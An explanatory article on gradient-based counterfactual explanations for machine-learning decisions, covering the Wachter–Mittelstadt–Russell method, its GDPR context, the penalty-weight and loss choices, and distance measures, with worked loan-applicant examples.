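# Gradient-based counterfactual explanations: the method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell and its dependence on differentiable models

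## What a counterfactual explanation is and where the method came from

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how an input would have had to differ for a model to give a different output. In the usual example, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), a paper about both European data protection law and computation. The paper also contains a method for finding such explanations automatically, which keeps the model fixed and changes the applicant's data in small steps until the output changes.

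Income is one *feature* of the applicant, a number that the model takes as input. Her debts or her years in the same job might be others. The model computes a *score* from these features, and the bank lends if the score reaches some threshold. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the *decision boundary*, which separates refusals from loans. The model also contains numbers called weights, which the bank's engineers set by *training*. They run the model on records of past loans and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the scores fit the known outcomes better. To find out which way to adjust them, they usually compute a *gradient*, the list of rates at which the error changes as each weight changes. One can also hold the weights fixed and compute how fast the score changes as each feature changes. The search for a counterfactual follows a gradient of this kind.

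Suppose the bank lends at scores of 0.5 and above, the applicant scores 0.2, and every extra £1,000 of income adds 0.02 to her score. She is 0.3 short, so she needs another £15,000, which gives the £45,000 figure. In a model this simple, one division gives the answer. In a neural network, the effect of each feature can depend on its own value and on the other features, so a search has to take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat.

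Wachter and colleagues give the explanation a fixed form: the model returned score p because the variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on; if V had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else held constant, the model would have returned score p′. In the loan example, V is income alone. Anyone who can run the model can check the second half by entering the altered values and reading the score. The "because" in the first half means only that changing the values in this way would change the score from p to p′.

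Many altered inputs satisfy this definition. An income of £200,000 would presumably secure the loan too, but knowing that is not much use to someone who needs to earn only £45,000. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the "closest possible world", an idea they take from David Lewis and other philosophers who studied statements of the form "if A had happened, B would have happened". Roughly, one judges such a statement by considering the situations in which A happens and which otherwise differ least from the actual one. For a model, a "world" is a set of input values, and closeness is a distance that somebody has to define. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers never agreed on how to measure closeness, and they leave the measure to be chosen case by case. They also allow an explanation to offer several nearby worlds, which may help more than the single closest one because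 the smallest change might be to something the person cannot alter.

Wachter and colleagues also adapt a well-known philosophical condition on knowledge, that a person S who knows p would not believe p if p were false. In their version, if q were false, S would not believe p. On their account, q then explains S's belief, whether or not q has any bearing on the truth of p. Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, even though it has no bearing on whether the person is trustworthy. When S is a credit model, the explanation describes only the model. Finding it therefore requires no theory of what makes people repay loans, and it provides no evidence about what does.

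### The dispute over a right to explanation

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, to take effect in 2018, and in the meantime scholars disagreed about whether it entitled people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman thought that it did. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in an earlier article with Luciano Floridi, argued that it did not. The Regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, a part of the preamble that has no binding force. Its binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and colleagues take to mean a general overview of the system and not the reasons for a particular decision. The safeguards also apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. (Courts have since ruled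 on parts of this question.)

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues kept to this reading of the law and looked for something that organisations could offer anyway. There were also practical objections to explaining decisions. A modern neural network may have millions of internal variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson, and companies do not want to disclose models that contain trade secrets or that applicants could learn to game. Both objections are to explaining the model, but a decision can be explained without doing that. A counterfactual shows the applicant only her own data, an altered version of it and the two outcomes. Wachter and colleagues wanted organisations to provide counterfactuals on request for every automated decision, favourable or not, including those in which a human had some part.

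Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell say an explanation should help the person affected understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result in future. A counterfactual is perhaps most useful for contesting a decision. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data about themselves, but the organisation need not tell them which data mattered, and a person might have to check tens of thousands of items. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have lent to her if her income were £45,000, and she already earns £46,000, she knows to dispute its record of her income.

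The statement is less reliable as advice about the future. It holds only if the bank still uses the same model when she applies again and her other data stay the same as her income rises. A change of career, for example, might raise her income but also change other data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell raise both problems, and suggest that an organisation could commit by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period.

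There is some disagreement about whether counterfactuals help people *understand* a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review by Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), argues that they do not explicitly answer the "why" question. In its example, a bank refuses a mortgage to an applicant called Alice. Telling her that her credit score was too low would explain why, while telling her that she would have got the mortgage with $10,000 more income tells her what to do. This view seems too strict, because Alice does learn that the decision depended on her income and by how much she fell short. But she does not learn how the model combines her income with everything else, or what other changes would have worked. A counterfactual can also help an applicant understand a decision without giving her a way to change it. If she hears that the bank would have lent to her had she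 been ten years younger, she has learnt something about the decision and may have grounds for a complaint, but she can do nothing to qualify.

### Local surrogates and feature importance

Most explanation methods in machine learning at the time worked differently. LIME, a widely used one from 2016, samples points near the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. This *local surrogate* then stands in for the complicated model. Its accuracy depends on the size of the neighbourhood it has to cover. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this by fitting straight lines to a wavy curve of a single variable, around the same point but over ranges of different widths. Some of the lines slope up and others slope down. Suppose someone wants a score of −10 or lower. The line that matches the curve exactly at the starting point predicts −10 at an input of −2.5, where the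 true score is 91.5. Two of the other lines predict a score of 0 for every input, and another predicts −10 near 0.9, which is a local peak of the curve. The counterfactual answer is an input of 2.15, where the curve does reach the target.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the surrogates are used to predict scores far from the region where they were fitted. The authors concede that the two approaches are generally incomparable, and that a counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know the local slope. A gradient is also a local linear description of the model, so the search for a counterfactual relies on the same sort of information as the first of those misleading lines. However, the search uses the gradient only to choose the next step, then computes it again at the new point. The applicant receives the model's real output at the final point. The search may fail to find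 a good point, but checking the point it does find doesn't require trusting an approximation of the model.

Feature importance methods give each feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. SHAP, the best known, might attribute a 2.5% increase in a borrower's estimated probability of default to the size of the loan. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) object that such numbers explain the prediction but not the decision. A feature can shift the score a good deal without moving it across the threshold, so it can have a large weight and no effect on whether the bank lends. And if the two most important features in a refusal are income and loan amount, the weights do not show whether changing either one would reverse the decision, whether both would have to change, or whether even that would not be enough. Fernández-Loría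 and colleagues add, fairly, that the designers of these methods never meant them to explain decisions.

### Forerunners

The idea of explaining a decision by what would have reversed it is older than 2017. Wachter and colleagues find it in the rule-based programs of early AI. If a program recommended a tax cut because inflation was high and there was a trade deficit, it in effect gave two counterfactuals, one for each condition. These explanations were limited because people had written the conditions and had already decided what counted as high inflation.

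The closest forerunner they credit is Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, which deals with models that sort web pages so that advertisers can avoid objectionable ones. An explanation there is a set of words in the document such that deleting all of them changes the class the model assigns, but deleting only some of them does not. One page would no longer have counted as adult content without six of its words. Five were unsurprising, but the sixth, "welcome", looked like an error until the researchers recalled that adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Explanations typically contained about a dozen words, out of vocabularies of tens of thousands or more. The search uses only the model's scores and doesn't require a gradient.

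Wachter and colleagues thought that this procedure would not extend easily to continuous quantities such as income, or even to adding words. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that readers had mistaken a general framework for one about text, and they call it the first framework for counterfactual explanations of decisions. Provost is an author of both papers, so the claim is not neutral, but the dates support it as far as the basic idea goes. Their extension resets input values instead of deleting words. For a suspicious card payment abroad, for example, it substitutes the cardholder's home country and checks whether the payment is still flagged. This works well for finding which inputs a decision depends on. It is less suited to finding how far a number has to move, such as the £45,000 income the loan applicant would need.

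Earlier work had studied this kind of problem as *inverse classification*, the task of choosing feature values so that a classifier assigns a desired class. Mannino and Koushik (2000), in *The cost-minimizing inverse classification problem*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate answers and repeatedly selects and recombines the better ones. Chen and Huang (2003), in *Credit scoring and rejected instances reassigning through evolutionary computation techniques*, applied methods from the same family to rejected credit applications. Aggarwal, Chen and Han (2009), in *A Framework for Inverse Classification*, wanted to help firms use what they know about a customer to choose mailings that would get a response. They worked mainly with categories and searched through lists of training records.

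Gradients entered this literature by 2016 at the latest. Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers*, begin with a person who has failed to get a loan and wants to know what would change the outcome. Their method works for any differentiable classifier, which is to say any whose score has a well-defined gradient. Let f(x′) be the predicted probability of the unwanted outcome for an altered input x′. Leaving aside their separate prices for raising and lowering a feature, they solve

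minimise f(x′) subject to Σᵢ cᵢ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ B,

where cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit and B is a budget for all the changes together. Features such as age stay fixed. For one patient the procedure found changes that cut the predicted risk of cardiovascular disease from 32% to 3%. A few months later Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Inverse Classification*, dropped the restriction to particular kinds of classifier and turned to heuristic searches.

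Verma and colleagues are generous in crediting Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell with first proposing counterfactual explanations, since their own review says that earlier work on inverse classification had the same goals. The 2017 paper does not mention inverse classification, and it wrongly describes Martens and Provost as the only other machine learning researchers interested in changing a classifier's answer. The computation was not new either. As the paper points out, researchers were already running very similar searches to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them.

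What Wachter and colleagues added was, first of all, a different use for the result. Lash and colleagues were producing recommendations. The 2017 paper presents the altered input as an *explanation*, something an organisation could owe to the person it has made a decision about, and argues for this from the theory of knowledge and from the gaps in the GDPR. The mathematical problem changed accordingly. With a budget, one asks how far the risk can fall for a given amount of effort, and the answer will usually spend whatever the budget allows. Wachter and colleagues fix the score instead and ask for the smallest change that reaches it:

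minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where f is now the model's score, y′ the target and d the distance from the original input x. An explanation needs this version, because "you were £15,000 short" is a fact about the decision, while the best use of a budget depends on the budget. They then turned the problem into a single loss that the ordinary software for training a neural network can minimise, and proposed a distance that tends to leave most features unchanged.

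Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell attribute the efficiency of this search to the differentiability of leading models, which seems at odds with their paper's title, "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box". The applicant does not need to know anything about the model's interior. Verma and colleagues go further and describe counterfactual explanations as applicable where one can only submit inputs and read the predictions. Anyone with that access can test the statement about £45,000, but finding the figure by gradient descent also requires the gradient.

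## The loss that trades prediction change against distance

The search for a counterfactual follows the gradient of a *loss*, a number that the software computes for each candidate input x′ and tries to make as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues modelled theirs on the objective that engineers minimise in training. Write w for the model's weights, and xᵢ and yᵢ for the data and the known outcome of past case i. Training then means solving

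minimise over w: Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ(w),

where ℓ measures the error on one case and ρ penalises extreme weights. For a counterfactual, the input varies instead, and Equation 2 of the paper is

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared gap between the score and the target is the *prediction loss*. The distance d penalises departure from the applicant's real data, much as ρ penalises extreme weights. The positive number λ sets how heavily the prediction loss counts. Whoever runs the search chooses the target y′, which takes the place of the known outcome.

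The maximum over λ has no counterpart in training. Engineers usually accept some error on the training data, because a model that fits every example has probably memorised noise. Error is less acceptable in a counterfactual, because it makes the explanation false. For example, a bank would misinform an applicant if it told her that she would have scored 0.5 with certain data when the model gives those data 0.4.

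### From a constraint to a penalty

If the prediction for x′ differs from the target, even slightly, the squared gap is positive, and the maximum over λ is infinite because λ has no upper limit. If the prediction equals the target, the gap is zero and only the distance remains. Minimising over x′ therefore picks the nearest input whose prediction equals the target, which solves the original constrained problem without a separate constraint.

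No computer can work with an infinite λ, so Wachter and colleagues pick a value, solve for x′, raise λ and solve again, until the solution is "sufficiently close". Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, use a similar loss and give the procedure its usual name, the penalty function method. A short argument shows why it works. Let D be the distance to the true answer, the nearest input that hits the target. That input has a gap of zero, so its loss is D whatever λ is. The input that minimises the loss can't do worse, so for that input

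λ · gap² + distance ≤ D.

Hence gap² is at most D/λ, which goes to zero as λ grows. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* proves the general result that if the minimisers converge, they converge to a solution of the constrained problem. It also warns that some penalty functions have no minimum because they fall without limit. That can't happen here, since neither the squared gap nor the distance can be negative.

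The same inequality shows that the distance found at any finite λ is at most D, so a search that stops early proposes too small a change, never too large a one. The squared gap is flat at the target, so moving back slightly towards x barely increases the prediction loss but reduces the distance. The minimum therefore lies a little short of the target. *The Penalty Function Method* (Hauser, 2005) shows that this shortfall typically shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, so cutting it tenfold takes a λ ten times as large. In one of their experiments, Wachter and colleagues asked what would give certain women a predicted diabetes risk of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they print have a risk of 0.51. Such a gap hardly matters when describing a risk, but if a bank's cutoff for lending is exactly 0.5, a gap on the wrong side means that the applicant could make every change the explanation lists and still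 be refused.

All this assumes that some input reaches the target. If a bank's model never outputs a probability above 0.4 and the target is 0.5, then every x′ has an infinite maximum over λ, and Equation 2 has no meaningful solution. Restrictions on the inputs can have the same effect, such as keeping each feature within the range seen in the training data. The stepwise procedure still returns an input. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) notes that as λ grows, the result either meets the target or is a local minimum of the squared gap, a point where no small change brings the score closer. In the example, it might be an input that scores 0.4, or one at a lower peak. The applicant could truthfully be told what either input would have scored, but neither would have got her the loan.

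A search can also end at such a point when the target is reachable elsewhere. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that nothing would have changed the decision, and an organisation that reported it as proof would be overstating it. The problem doesn't arise for a linear score with Wachter and colleagues' distance because, as Russell points out, the loss is then convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima) for every λ.

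### A linear score worked through

For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, where w now holds one weight for each feature, we can also solve for x′ by hand and see the effect of λ. Let g = y′ − f(x) be the initial gap between the target and the prediction, and let δ = x′ − x be the change in the input.

Take first the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared changes. The loss is λ(w·δ − g)² + ‖δ‖². At the minimum its gradient is zero, which gives δ = λ(g − w·δ)w. So δ is some multiple of w, and solving for the multiple gives

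δ = λg·w / (1 + λ‖w‖²), with a remaining shortfall of g / (1 + λ‖w‖²),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Every feature with a non-zero weight moves, however small λ is, and moves in proportion to its weight. As λ grows, the change approaches g·w/‖w‖², the shortest straight line to the decision boundary.

Wachter and colleagues recommend a different distance. They add up the absolute changes, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which puts features with different units on a common scale. Moving feature k by one MAD then costs 1 and moves the score by r_k = |w_k|·MAD_k. Any movement of the score is cheapest through the feature with the largest r, so that feature does all the work and the others stay put (unless two tie). If the score moves s towards the target, the loss is

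λ(|g| − s)² + s/r.

Setting the slope to zero gives a shortfall of |g| − s = 1/(2λr). This formula holds only while the shortfall is smaller than the original gap, |g|. When λ is below 1/(2|g|r), the distance term outweighs any improvement in the score, so the best x′ is x itself.

Now consider a bank whose model uses two features:

score = 0.05 × income (in £1,000s) + 0.2 × years in job − 3.

Applicants who score 0 or above get the loan. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 1.5 + 0.4 − 3 = −1.1, so g = 1.1. If the MADs are 8 for income and 3 for years, then r is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 for income and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for years. Years in the job has the larger r, so it is the only feature that will change, and it starts to change when λ exceeds 1/(2 × 1.1 × 0.6), which is about 0.76.

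| λ | MAD-weighted distance: years added | Resulting score | Squared Euclidean distance: income and years added | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.10 | £27 and 0.11 | −1.08 |
| 1 | 1.33 | −0.83 | £53 and 0.21 | −1.06 |
| 10 | 5.08 | −0.08 | £386 and 1.54 | −0.77 |
| 100 | 5.46 | −0.01 | £1,048 and 4.19 | −0.21 |
| No limit | 5.5 | 0 | £1,294 and 5.18 | 0 |

With the MAD-weighted distance, the explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had been in the job for seven and a half years instead of two. At λ = 10, the search would give a little over seven years, at which the bank would still refuse her. Raising her income alone to £52,000 would also have been enough, but that is a change of 2.75 MADs, compared with 1.83 for the extra years in the job.

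The same λ also has different effects in the two halves of the table. At λ = 10, one search has closed over 90% of the gap and the other only 30%. λ converts squared units of score into units of distance, so the right value depends on the scales of both. A value that worked for one model, or in another paper, is therefore little help in choosing λ for the next model.

Starting with a very large λ, rather than raising it in stages, makes the loss hard to minimise. With the squared Euclidean distance, the loss curves 1 + λ‖w‖² times as strongly along w as in every other direction. In the example, this ratio is about 5 at λ = 100 but over 4,000 at λ = 100,000. The loss then forms a narrow valley, and steps short enough to avoid overshooting across it make very slow progress along it. Raising λ gradually helps because each stage starts near the bottom of the next valley. Russell later regarded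 stability as "a major concern", since a counterfactual has to meet its target very closely and this requires a large λ. He compares the loss to Rosenbrock's "banana" function, a standard hard test for optimisers, and for linear models he went back to an explicit constraint.

Penalising the absolute gap instead of its square can avoid the need for very large values of λ. In the example the loss becomes λ(1.1 − s) + s/0.6. Each unit of score gained now lowers the penalty by λ and raises the distance term by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however close the target is. So when λ is below 1.67 the input doesn't change, and at any higher λ the answer is exactly 5.5 years. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* calls such a penalty exact, and shows that under fairly general conditions some finite weight is enough. Guerrero and Rojas use the absolute gap but still let λ go to infinity, which is largely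 unnecessary in theory with this penalty. The drawback is that the loss has a kink at the target. The penalty's slope doesn't shrink as x′ approaches the target, so plain gradient descent with a fixed step size tends to jump back and forth across the boundary instead of settling on it.

### The two conventions for λ

Much of the later literature attaches the weight to the distance. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), for instance, gives the general form as prediction loss plus λ times a penalty on the counterfactual, and cites Wachter and colleagues for the case where that penalty is the distance. To keep the two apart, call the weight on the distance κ:

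minimise (f(x′) − y′)² + κ·d(x, x′).

Dividing this by κ gives the original loss with λ = 1/κ and doesn't change which x′ is best, so the two conventions have the same solutions. Increasing λ until the prediction changes is therefore the same as decreasing κ until it does.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, put the weight on the distance but write that it increases iteratively until the score equals the target. The original instruction was to increase a weight on the prediction term, and following it here would give worse answers at every stage. In the bank's example with the MAD-weighted distance, κ = 0.1 adds 5.08 years, κ = 1 adds 1.33, and κ = 1.32 or higher returns the applicant's data unchanged. *Counterfactual Instances*, part of the documentation for the software library Alibi, also puts the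 weight on the distance, but correctly has the software start with a high value and lower it.

Pawelczyk and colleagues make a related slip in their algebra. Their formula for a linear score agrees with the Euclidean one above once κ replaces 1/λ, and leaves a shortfall of κg/(κ + ‖w‖²), which is zero only when κ is zero. They say that κ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1) meets the target exactly, but that value leaves a shortfall of g/‖w‖². The change they derive from it, g·w/‖w‖², is still correct as the limit when κ goes to zero.

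Other authors weight both terms, in which case only the ratio of the weights matters unless the loss has further terms. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) varied such weights on three standard datasets about income, reoffending and credit. A heavier weight on distance produced smaller changes, but fewer of them altered the decision. A heavier weight on the prediction loss had the opposite effect.

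Even a very large λ may not secure a valid counterfactual. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) compared ten methods on small neural networks, after deleting some input values and filling them in with estimates. On average, the model gave the desired class to 84.6% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method, and to 100% of those from each of the other nine. Leofante and colleagues then varied the trade-off on two datasets. On a dataset about concrete strength, validity remained high even with the setting at 0.98, on a scale where 1 means that only closeness counts. On a dataset about power plant output, it stayed around 80% even when they ignored distance altogether. They measured validity here by whether the proposed change works on the true data, so bad estimates of missing values may account for part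 of the shortfall. Leofante and colleagues attribute the failures to local minima, which is plausible because the trade-off cannot explain failures that occur when distance is ignored.

### Reading λ as a tolerance

Many implementations fix λ in advance instead of raising it. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, gives three reasons: the constrained problem is often hard to solve, an exact target may be unreachable, and a fixed λ can be naturally interpreted as the degree of tolerance the explanation permits.

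Kinjo makes the last point precise with generalised Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities with a loss where ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability model of the data. Begin by giving every candidate x′ a prior probability proportional to exp(−d(x, x′)), so that inputs near the applicant's own are the most probable. Then multiply by exp(−λ·ℓ), where ℓ is the prediction loss, to mark down the candidates that miss the target. The result is proportional to

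exp(−[λ·ℓ + d(x, x′)]).

The most probable candidate minimizes the expression in the bracket, which is the loss of Wachter and colleagues at a fixed λ. With the squared gap as ℓ, the factor exp(−λ·gap²) is a bell curve around the target with a standard deviation of 1/√(2λ). A λ of 10 therefore gives a tolerance of about 0.22 in the score, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires a λ of 5,000. As λ grows without limit, the tolerance shrinks to zero. Kinjo also describes a reading in which ℓ has a weight of 1 and the width of the prior sets the trade-off. This is the Bayesian form of the other convention for λ, and a small κ corresponds to a prior that allows large changes.

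In Kinjo's simulations, the target was a high value of a continuous outcome. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 increased the share of probability on successful candidates from about 0.09 to 0.68. The prediction loss of the most probable candidate fell from 8.24 at a weight of 0 to 0.045 at a weight of 1, and stayed near zero at higher weights. A moderate fixed weight can therefore be adequate, at least when it suits the scales of loss and distance.

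Kinjo says that the equivalence strengthens the theoretical case for minimising distance. I̶t is hard to see how it could do so by much.

Taking the exponential of the negative of any sum of two penalties gives a product of this kind, and the prior favours nearby inputs only because the user has chosen one that does. Kinjo accepts that this prior is the user's choice and does not describe how real data arise. However, the Bayesian form adds a distribution of candidates, from which one can pick by other rules, such as how well a candidate holds up if the person carries it out imprecisely.

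Whether a near miss is acceptable depends on the question. If someone wants to know what would bring a forecast to roughly a certain level, a close answer is good. But a loan decision has a threshold, and an applicant just below it is refused. A fixed λ is safe for her only if the bank also runs the model on the final x′ to check that the loan would be approved.

### The choice of prediction loss

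Squared error suits a target that is a specific value. In another experiment, Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give law students an average predicted grade. For a student predicted to do slightly better than average, the answer was a lower entrance exam score. Overshooting the target grade is as wrong as undershooting it, but in classification the applicant only has to get past the threshold. A classifier's output is also usually a probability, which creates a further difficulty.

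A typical classifier first computes an unbounded number z, the *logit*, and then converts it to a probability p between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The curve is almost flat at both ends, so large changes in z there barely alter p. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) calls this flattening *saturation* and tests for it by gradually brightening thirty random photographs from black to their normal intensity. In every case, the probability that an image classifier gave to its top class had leveled off by the time the photograph reached normal intensity.

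Saturation is a serious problem for squared error on the probability. The slope of (p − y′)² with respect to the logit is

2(p − y′) · p(1 − p).

For an applicant with p = 0.001 and a target of 0.5, the gradient is 2 × (−0.499) × 0.000999, or about −0.001. It is nearly zero even though her prediction is almost as far from the target as possible.

Suppose the bank lowers the constant in its formula from −3 to −8.8, so that the same applicant has a logit of −6.9 and a probability of about 0.001. With λ = 1,000 and the MAD-weighted distance, leaving her data unchanged gives a loss of about 249, while moving her to the boundary gives 11.5. But raising the logit initially reduces the prediction loss by about 1.0 per unit and adds 1.67 to the distance, so a search that starts from her own data and reduces the loss in small steps never moves unless λ exceeds roughly 1,700. With squared error on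 the logit, a λ of 0.12 is enough.

*GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same problem in practice. The researchers were searching for sounds that would most strongly raise or lower the output of a singing detector. After very few steps the probability reached 0 or 1, the gradient vanished and the search stalled, so they switched to the logit, the number the network computes before the sigmoid. In principle, making this switch for a counterfactual doesn't change the answer to the constrained problem, because "p = 0.5" and "z = 0" describe the same inputs. It does require access to the logit, or to a probability precise enough to convert back.

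Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, also avoids saturation. For a desired class with probability p, the loss is −log p and its slope with respect to the logit is −(1 − p). *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper about tracing the outputs of language models to their training data, treats the factor 1 − p as a problem because it makes the gradient vanish when the model is already confident of the right answer. But a counterfactual search usually starts with the desired class improbable, where the factor is close to 1.

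Cross-entropy keeps falling as p approaches 1, which no finite logit reaches, so raising λ pushes the answer ever further past the boundary. For the original applicant, whose logit is −1.1, a search with the MAD-weighted distance stops where λ(1 − p)r = 1. At λ = 10 this gives a probability of 0.83 and 13.5 added years in the job, and at λ = 100 it gives 0.98 and 25.9 years, although 5.5 years would be enough to reach the boundary. Squared error also overshoots if the target is a probability of 1. This is Alibi's default, with a tolerance of 0.05, and reaching a probability of 0.95 takes this applicant about 20 added years. The user can lower the target, or use the general form of cross-entropy with a target of 0.5. Its slope is p − 0.5, so it doesn't saturate at the start of the search or overshoot at the end.

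Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, object to losses that aim at 0 or 1 for this reason, that they encourage larger changes than the decision requires. They use a *hinge loss* on the logit instead:

max(0, 1 − s·z),

where s is 1 if the desired class is the positive one and −1 if it is the negative one. For an applicant who wants a loan, the loss falls steadily at a slope of −1 until the logit reaches 1, and is zero from there on. Like the absolute gap, it needs only a finite λ.

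| Prediction loss | Slope with respect to the logit at p = 0.001 | Probability at which the loss is lowest | Years the applicant would need to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the probability, target 0.5 | −0.001 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Squared error on the logit, target 0 | −13.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Cross-entropy, target 1 | −0.999 | 1 | No finite number |
| Hinge loss on the logit | −1 | 0.73 and above | 10.5 |

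The hinge loss still overshoots, since a logit of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73. In the example it nearly doubles the number of years. Some margin is useful because it protects the applicant against a small shortfall or rounding error, but the choice of 1 has no basis in the bank's decision.

*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) lets the user choose between hinge loss and cross-entropy, and recommends cross-entropy when the counterfactual's predicted probability should closely match the desired class. Its hinge loss uses the model's "predicted outcome" where Mothilal and colleagues use the logit. If that outcome is a probability p, the loss for a positive target is 1 − p, which reaches zero only at certainty and, like squared error, saturates at the start of the search. The hinge therefore has to act on the logit z, and the user can then set the margin to fit the decision. With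 max(0, 0.1 − z), the counterfactual for the applicant would be six more years in the job, half a year above the minimum.

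## How the distance decides which features change

A model's decision boundary contains many inputs, and the prediction loss is the same for all of them. The distance has to pick one, so it settles whether a refused applicant hears about her income, her years in the job or both. Wachter and colleagues try three distances on the same data. With Δₖ for the change in feature k, they are

- the squared Euclidean distance, Σₖ Δₖ²
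- the squared Euclidean distance with each term divided by the feature's standard deviation, Σₖ Δₖ²/SDₖ
- the MAD-weighted distance, Σₖ |Δₖ|/MADₖ.

They call the MAD-weighted distance "a sensible first choice", to be refined for the subject and the task.

### Why absolute changes leave most features alone

Suppose a model has only two features, so that the applicant is a point on a flat map and the decision boundary is a slanted straight line. The points at a given Euclidean distance from her form a circle. If the circle grows until it touches the line, it touches at the point directly opposite her, and getting there means changing both features. The points at a given total of absolute changes form a diamond, with corners due north, south, east and west of her. A growing diamond normally meets the line at a corner, where only one feature has changed. (If the line runs parallel to a side,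 all the points on that side tie.)

Under a squared distance, increasing the change in a feature from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the distance, while increasing it from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.21. Small changes to every useful feature therefore add up to a smaller distance than a large change to one. Under an absolute distance, every extra 0.1 adds the same amount, which is why only one feature changed for the loan applicant in the previous section.

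The decision boundary of a neural network curves, so the best feature to change can differ along the way, and the counterfactual may change two or three features. Limits on the inputs have a similar effect, because once the best feature reaches its limit, the search has to change the next best one.

A small total change can still involve many features. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) defends the sum of absolute changes as a measure of total effort, provided that the features are independent and effort grows in proportion to each change. Counting the changed features is useful for a different reason, which is that people can attend to only a few things at once and may prefer fewer changes even if they take more effort overall. In experiments with credit data, Russell listed counterfactuals in order of MAD-weighted distance, and the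 number of changed features rose and fell along the lists.

Gradient descent can't minimise the number of changed features directly. Each feature adds 0 to the count if it stays the same and 1 if it changes by any amount, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Mothilal and colleagues leave the count out of their loss and afterwards reset slightly changed features to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the decision holds. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) sets a maximum on the number of changed features, which is possible because it uses integer programming instead of gradients.

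Wachter and colleagues also defend absolute changes with an argument about errors in the data. If errors in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution (one with a sharp peak at zero and fairly heavy tails), then the nearest counterfactual is also the most likely set of errors that would account for the decision. This argument is reasonable when the applicant wants to check her records, but it isn't relevant to which changes she would find easiest to make.

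### Putting features on one scale

The MAD of a feature is the median distance between its values in the training data and their median. If seven customers earn £22,000, £26,000, £30,000, £34,000, £38,000, £42,000 and £46,000, the median is £34,000. The distances from it, in thousands of pounds, are 12, 8, 4, 0, 4, 8 and 12. Their median is 8, so the MAD is £8,000. The standard deviation also happens to be £8,000.

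If a clerk types an extra zero and the last income becomes £460,000, the MAD is still £8,000, because increasing the largest distance doesn't change the middle one. The standard deviation, however, rises to about £150,000. Dividing by it instead of the MAD would make every change of income look nearly nineteen times smaller, so one bad record could fill the bank's explanations with advice to earn more.

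Dividing by the MAD also lets a feature that varies widely across the data change a lot while the counterfactual stays "close", as Wachter and colleagues intend. *Latent-CF* (2020) describes the distance as discouraging changes to features that hardly vary. The method thus uses variation *between* people as a guide to how far one person's value might reasonably move. Sometimes this is a fair guide, but age also varies widely between people, and a person cannot choose to change it.

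### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues compare the three distances on records of American law students. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which uses data from the same source, describes a survey of 163 law schools with information on 21,790 students. A neural network predicts a student's first-year grade average from their grade average before law school, their score on the LSAT entrance exam, and their race, coded 0 for white and 1 for Black. For each of five students, the search looks for an input that gives a prediction of 0, which represents an average student, so students predicted to be above average get a counterfactual that lowers their prediction.

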